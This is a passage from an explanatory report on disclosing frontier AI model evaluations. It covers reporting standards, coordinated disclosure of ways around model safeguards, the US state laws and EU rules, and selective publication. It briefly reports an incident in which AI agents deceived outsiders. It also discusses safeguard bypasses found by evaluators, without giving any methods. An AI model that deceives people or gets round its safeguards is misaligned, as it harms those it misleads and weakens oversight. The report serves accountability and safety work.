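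All three reviewers had helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard, but they let the companies' safety teams comment on the assessments. They also chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time. Some other companies had published too little to compare.

The omissions affected what readers could conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. However, the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests.

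OpenAI gave o3 an easier version of SecureBio's virology test, in which the model picks one answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so o3 appeared to be no better. When SecureBio used its harder version, in which a model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which version it used but didn't explain how this might affect the result. However, SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out.

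STREAM measures the quality of reporting, so a company could get full marks for a bad test by describing it honestly enough for readers to see that it is bad. The standard can't show whether the company is telling the truth. It also doesn't fully cover red teaming or uplift trials, though McCaslin and colleagues give some preliminary advice on the trials.

### Telling developers about flaws in safeguards

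Software security has long used a procedure called coordinated disclosure to report flaws without alerting attackers. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, they agree on a publication date, and the maker fixes the flaw before then.

Evaluators who find a way around an AI model's safeguards would send the developer the complete bypass over a secure channel. They would also try it on other companies' models, because it may work on those too, and tell any company affected. After the developer has changed its safeguards, the evaluators would try the bypass again, along with close variations, because blocking one prompt may leave many similar ones working. They can then publish the kind of weakness, how long it took to find and whether the fix held, but not the prompts.

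A deadline matters because someone else may find the same bypass. If the chance of this is 3% each week, it is about 33% over 13 weeks (1 − 0.97¹³). A developer that can delay publication indefinitely also has less reason to hurry. But if the deadline passes without a fix, publishing only that the flaw exists is usually enough. Users then know not to rely on the safeguard, and attackers still have to find the method themselves.

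UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5 followed this pattern, except that there was no successful retest. The public knows how long the institute's bypass took to find, but not how it worked.

The procedure doesn't work for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Publishing a bypass for such a model would mostly help attackers, however long the evaluators waited. They should still report that the bypass exists, since other companies may be deciding whether to release their own weights.

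### What the law requires

The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and the law has applied since January 2026. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. According to the law firm ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and say whether outside evaluators took part. A system card can meet these requirements. Companies may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These grounds are close to the four reasons above, but neither state's law mentions protecting a test from being spoiled, so a company would have to use one of the listed grounds to withhold its secret questions.

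New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Late changes brought it closer to California's law (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a company that redacts information must describe what kind it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and must keep the original for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

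Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, regulators receive much more information than the public. Companies that sign the code send the EU's AI Office a full report on each of their riskiest models. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and may leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

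These rules should make it harder for a large company to publish nothing, but they leave important gaps. The RAISE Act requires only summaries of results, so a company could comply without publishing a sample question or a human baseline. The company must say how much outside evaluators were involved, but not what they concluded. Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less don't have to publish any risk results, even if their models are just as capable.

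The hospital result could also fall outside New York's law, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An attack on one hospital might not reach either threshold.

Another weakness is that a company can publish its report on the day it releases the model, which is too late to give the public an early warning. Officials may hear sooner, because large developers must send New York a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* reports that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and six weeks could easily fall between two summaries.

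Both states also require developers to report serious incidents to officials, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, or sooner if lives are in immediate danger. The public may not see these reports, because they are exempt from public-records requests in New York and, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), in California.

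The New York law probably wouldn't have required UK AISI to report its July incident, even if the institute had been a developer in that state. Nobody was hurt, and the law's provision on deception covers models that deceive their own developer, whereas these agents deceived outsiders. Similar disclosures by companies could therefore remain voluntary.

### Whether to trust a partly secret report

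When testers withhold details, the public has to trust their account of what is missing. Companies in other industries have abused such trust. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

Giving auditors private access to withheld material is a partial solution. An independent expert could read the questions and transcripts, rerun part of the test and publish a statement that the public summary is fair. The auditor should also say what they saw and how long they had, because a statement based on a few hours with the company's slides is weak evidence. As with red teamers, it also matters whether the auditor hopes for more work from the company.

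Companies can also mislead without lying, by publishing only the tests that went well. Suppose one in five models is dangerous, and a test gives a worrying result for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. Companies run the test on only half of all models and don't publish worrying results. If a company publishes nothing, readers can't tell whether it ran the test, and the probability that its model is dangerous rises only from 20% to about 30%. If readers know that the company ran the test and published nothing, the probability rises to about 69%.

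Registering each test before it starts would make bad results much harder to hide, even if companies never have to publish them. A company that doesn't want to reveal an unreleased model could register the test privately with a government institute, which would publish the entry on the day the model is released. Informal tests that nobody registered would still stay hidden.

A developer may also want to review an outside evaluator's text before publication. It has good reasons to check for trade secrets and dangerous details, and it may spot factual errors. But a developer that can change the conclusions can turn a warning into reassurance. The two sides should agree on the terms of the review before the evaluator sees any results, while neither knows whether they will be embarrassing. The contract could give the developer two weeks to correct factual errors and request cuts for one of the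 four reasons. The evaluator would keep control of the conclusions, and disputes would go to a third party. The evaluator should also be free to say that something has been cut.

Individual experts are in a weaker position. A virologist who signs a confidentiality agreement and then gets an alarming answer from a model may be unable to tell anyone except the company, even if the company does nothing. An agreement could keep the answer secret from the public but let the virologist report it to a named government body and say publicly that they took part in the test. Companies might worry this would lead to exaggerated claims, but officials could check a claim against the transcript before acting on it.

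An evaluator with the right to publish might still soften its wording, because it depends on the company for access to the company's next model. Publication rights also don't help if the government that funds an evaluator would rather keep a result quiet, since a contract with an AI company doesn't bind the government.
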